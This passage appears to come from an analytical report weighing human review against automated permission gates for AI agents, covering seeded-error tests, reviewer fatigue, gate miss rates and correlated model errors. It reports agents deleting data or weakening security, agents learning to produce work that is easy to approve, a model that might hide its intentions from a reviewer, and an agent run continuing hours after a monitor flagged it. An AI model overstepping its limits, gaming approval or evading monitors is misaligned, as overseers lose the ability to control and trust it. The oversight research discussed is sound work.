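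Seeds don't have to look perfect to be useful. In an earlier study, airport screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Yet Buser and colleagues found that a screener's score on projected images predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Scores were less reliable when screeners caught more than 90% of the images, so the images had to be difficult enough.

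The seeds also change the catch rate they are meant to measure. Adding 385 of them to the 100,000 actions raises the base rate almost fivefold, so people will probably catch a larger share than they would without the test. Keeping the increase to 10% would require spreading the seeds over nearly four million prompts, which only a very large company or the agent's developer could do. If the company seeds permanently, though, the higher catch rate is the true one, because the test is then part of the safeguard.

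Where the seeds enter the process matters too. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose planting flaws throughout an AI company's internal agent activity and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the people behind them. Regulators already require a similar test of clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. Such a test measures the whole system, but it has to be very large to measure the people well. A company would have to plant about 3,500 seeds to get 385 past a gate that catches 89%. Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has yet published such a test of the human reviewers, although Apollo has run them on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated gates.

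Real defects can reveal kinds of error that the planted errors should have included. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies record, for a random sample of AI-written work, what kind of human review it had, which defects turned up, how serious they were, and whether people found them during review or later.

### Repair the review or replace it?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies design agents makes people less able to oversee them. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work, and the agent produces more than they can follow. Over time they also lose the skills they need to judge its work. If developers then train agents on what users approve, careless approvals may teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve. In the model's terms, c keeps falling as long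 as people use the agent.

Their remedies are meant to raise c again. They recommend asking reviewers for their own view before showing them the agent's, reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement, and rotating people between tasks. They also recommend planting errors and giving reviewers who miss one a break or retraining, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. Drawing on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) add in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people can step in usefully only if they know the system's limits, can see what it does and can control it. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share that responsibility with users.

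The evidence that people approve carelessly is strong, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Mitchell and her co-authors also don't show that their remedies would bring people anywhere near the 89% rate of Anthropic's gate.

The case for gates rests partly on that figure and partly on how users respond to prompts. Trębacz and colleagues point out that users who tire of prompts switch to a mode with no restrictions or write rules that allow almost anything. Tiresome prompts can therefore reduce the number of actions reviewed. In their tests on artificial cases, OpenAI's automated reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far, for example by deleting data or weakening security settings. They warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee and wouldn't reliably stop a model that deliberately hid its intentions.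 Both companies gain commercially when agents stop less often, but the broad allow-rules show that the frustration they describe is real.

Gates still miss many harmful actions when requests are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested an earlier version of Anthropic's gate on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The agent took 142 actions that went too far, and the system let 115 of them (81%) through. It also blocked 20% of the acceptable actions. Some of the misses were file edits that the gate didn't examine, but it also missed 70% of the excessive actions it did examine. In the worked example, a gate with an 81% miss rate would let 81 harmful actions through, nearly as many as Anthropic's testers would.

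So the better choice depends on which errors the agent makes. A gate is clearly better at stopping commands that look dangerous in themselves. For actions that are wrong only because of what the user meant, neither side has shown that its approach works at scale, though the user at least knows what they meant. Both sides accept some mixture of the two. Mitchell and her co-authors want automated checks for anything that needs no judgement, and Anthropic wants people to review high-stakes changes. A company could also let the gate block an action immediately, then give a person several minutes to decide whether to lift the block. About one in 11 of the cases that person reviewed would be harmful, which would keep them in practice.

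### Where the extrapolation is weakest

The largest unknown is the base rate, the share of an agent's proposed actions that are harmful. Escaped errors rise in proportion to it, so if it were 1% instead of 0.1%, every count of escaped errors in the first table would be ten times as high. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many actions people or gates approve, but not how many proposed actions would have done harm.

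The professional catch rates are the next weakest part of the prediction. An agent's user often has nothing like the pharmacists' prescription to check the work against. Problems are also rarer in the example, where one action in 1,000 is harmful, than they were for the pharmacists, who saw one wrong dose in 28. The Boston radiologists faced far rarer problems than the pharmacists did, but they still saw about one cancer in 100 cases. For problems rarer than that, the prediction relies mainly on evidence from a computer game.

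Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session of routine ones, so their 13.6% rate already includes much of the effect of rarity, tiredness and trust, and lowering it further for these would also be a mistake. The pharmacists' rate includes less of these effects, but nobody has measured how the three combine, and they may overlap.

Hospital technicians mostly make separate mistakes, but thousands of copies of one AI model can make the same mistake in the same situation. If reviewers don't recognise it, they will miss nearly every instance. An average of 86 escaped errors a month could therefore mean very few in most months and several hundred in one.

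Finally, the formula counts an error as caught even if it is caught too late. Catching an error at approval, before the agent acts, prevents the harm, while monitoring after the action can only limit the damage. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run did not end for another two and a half hours.
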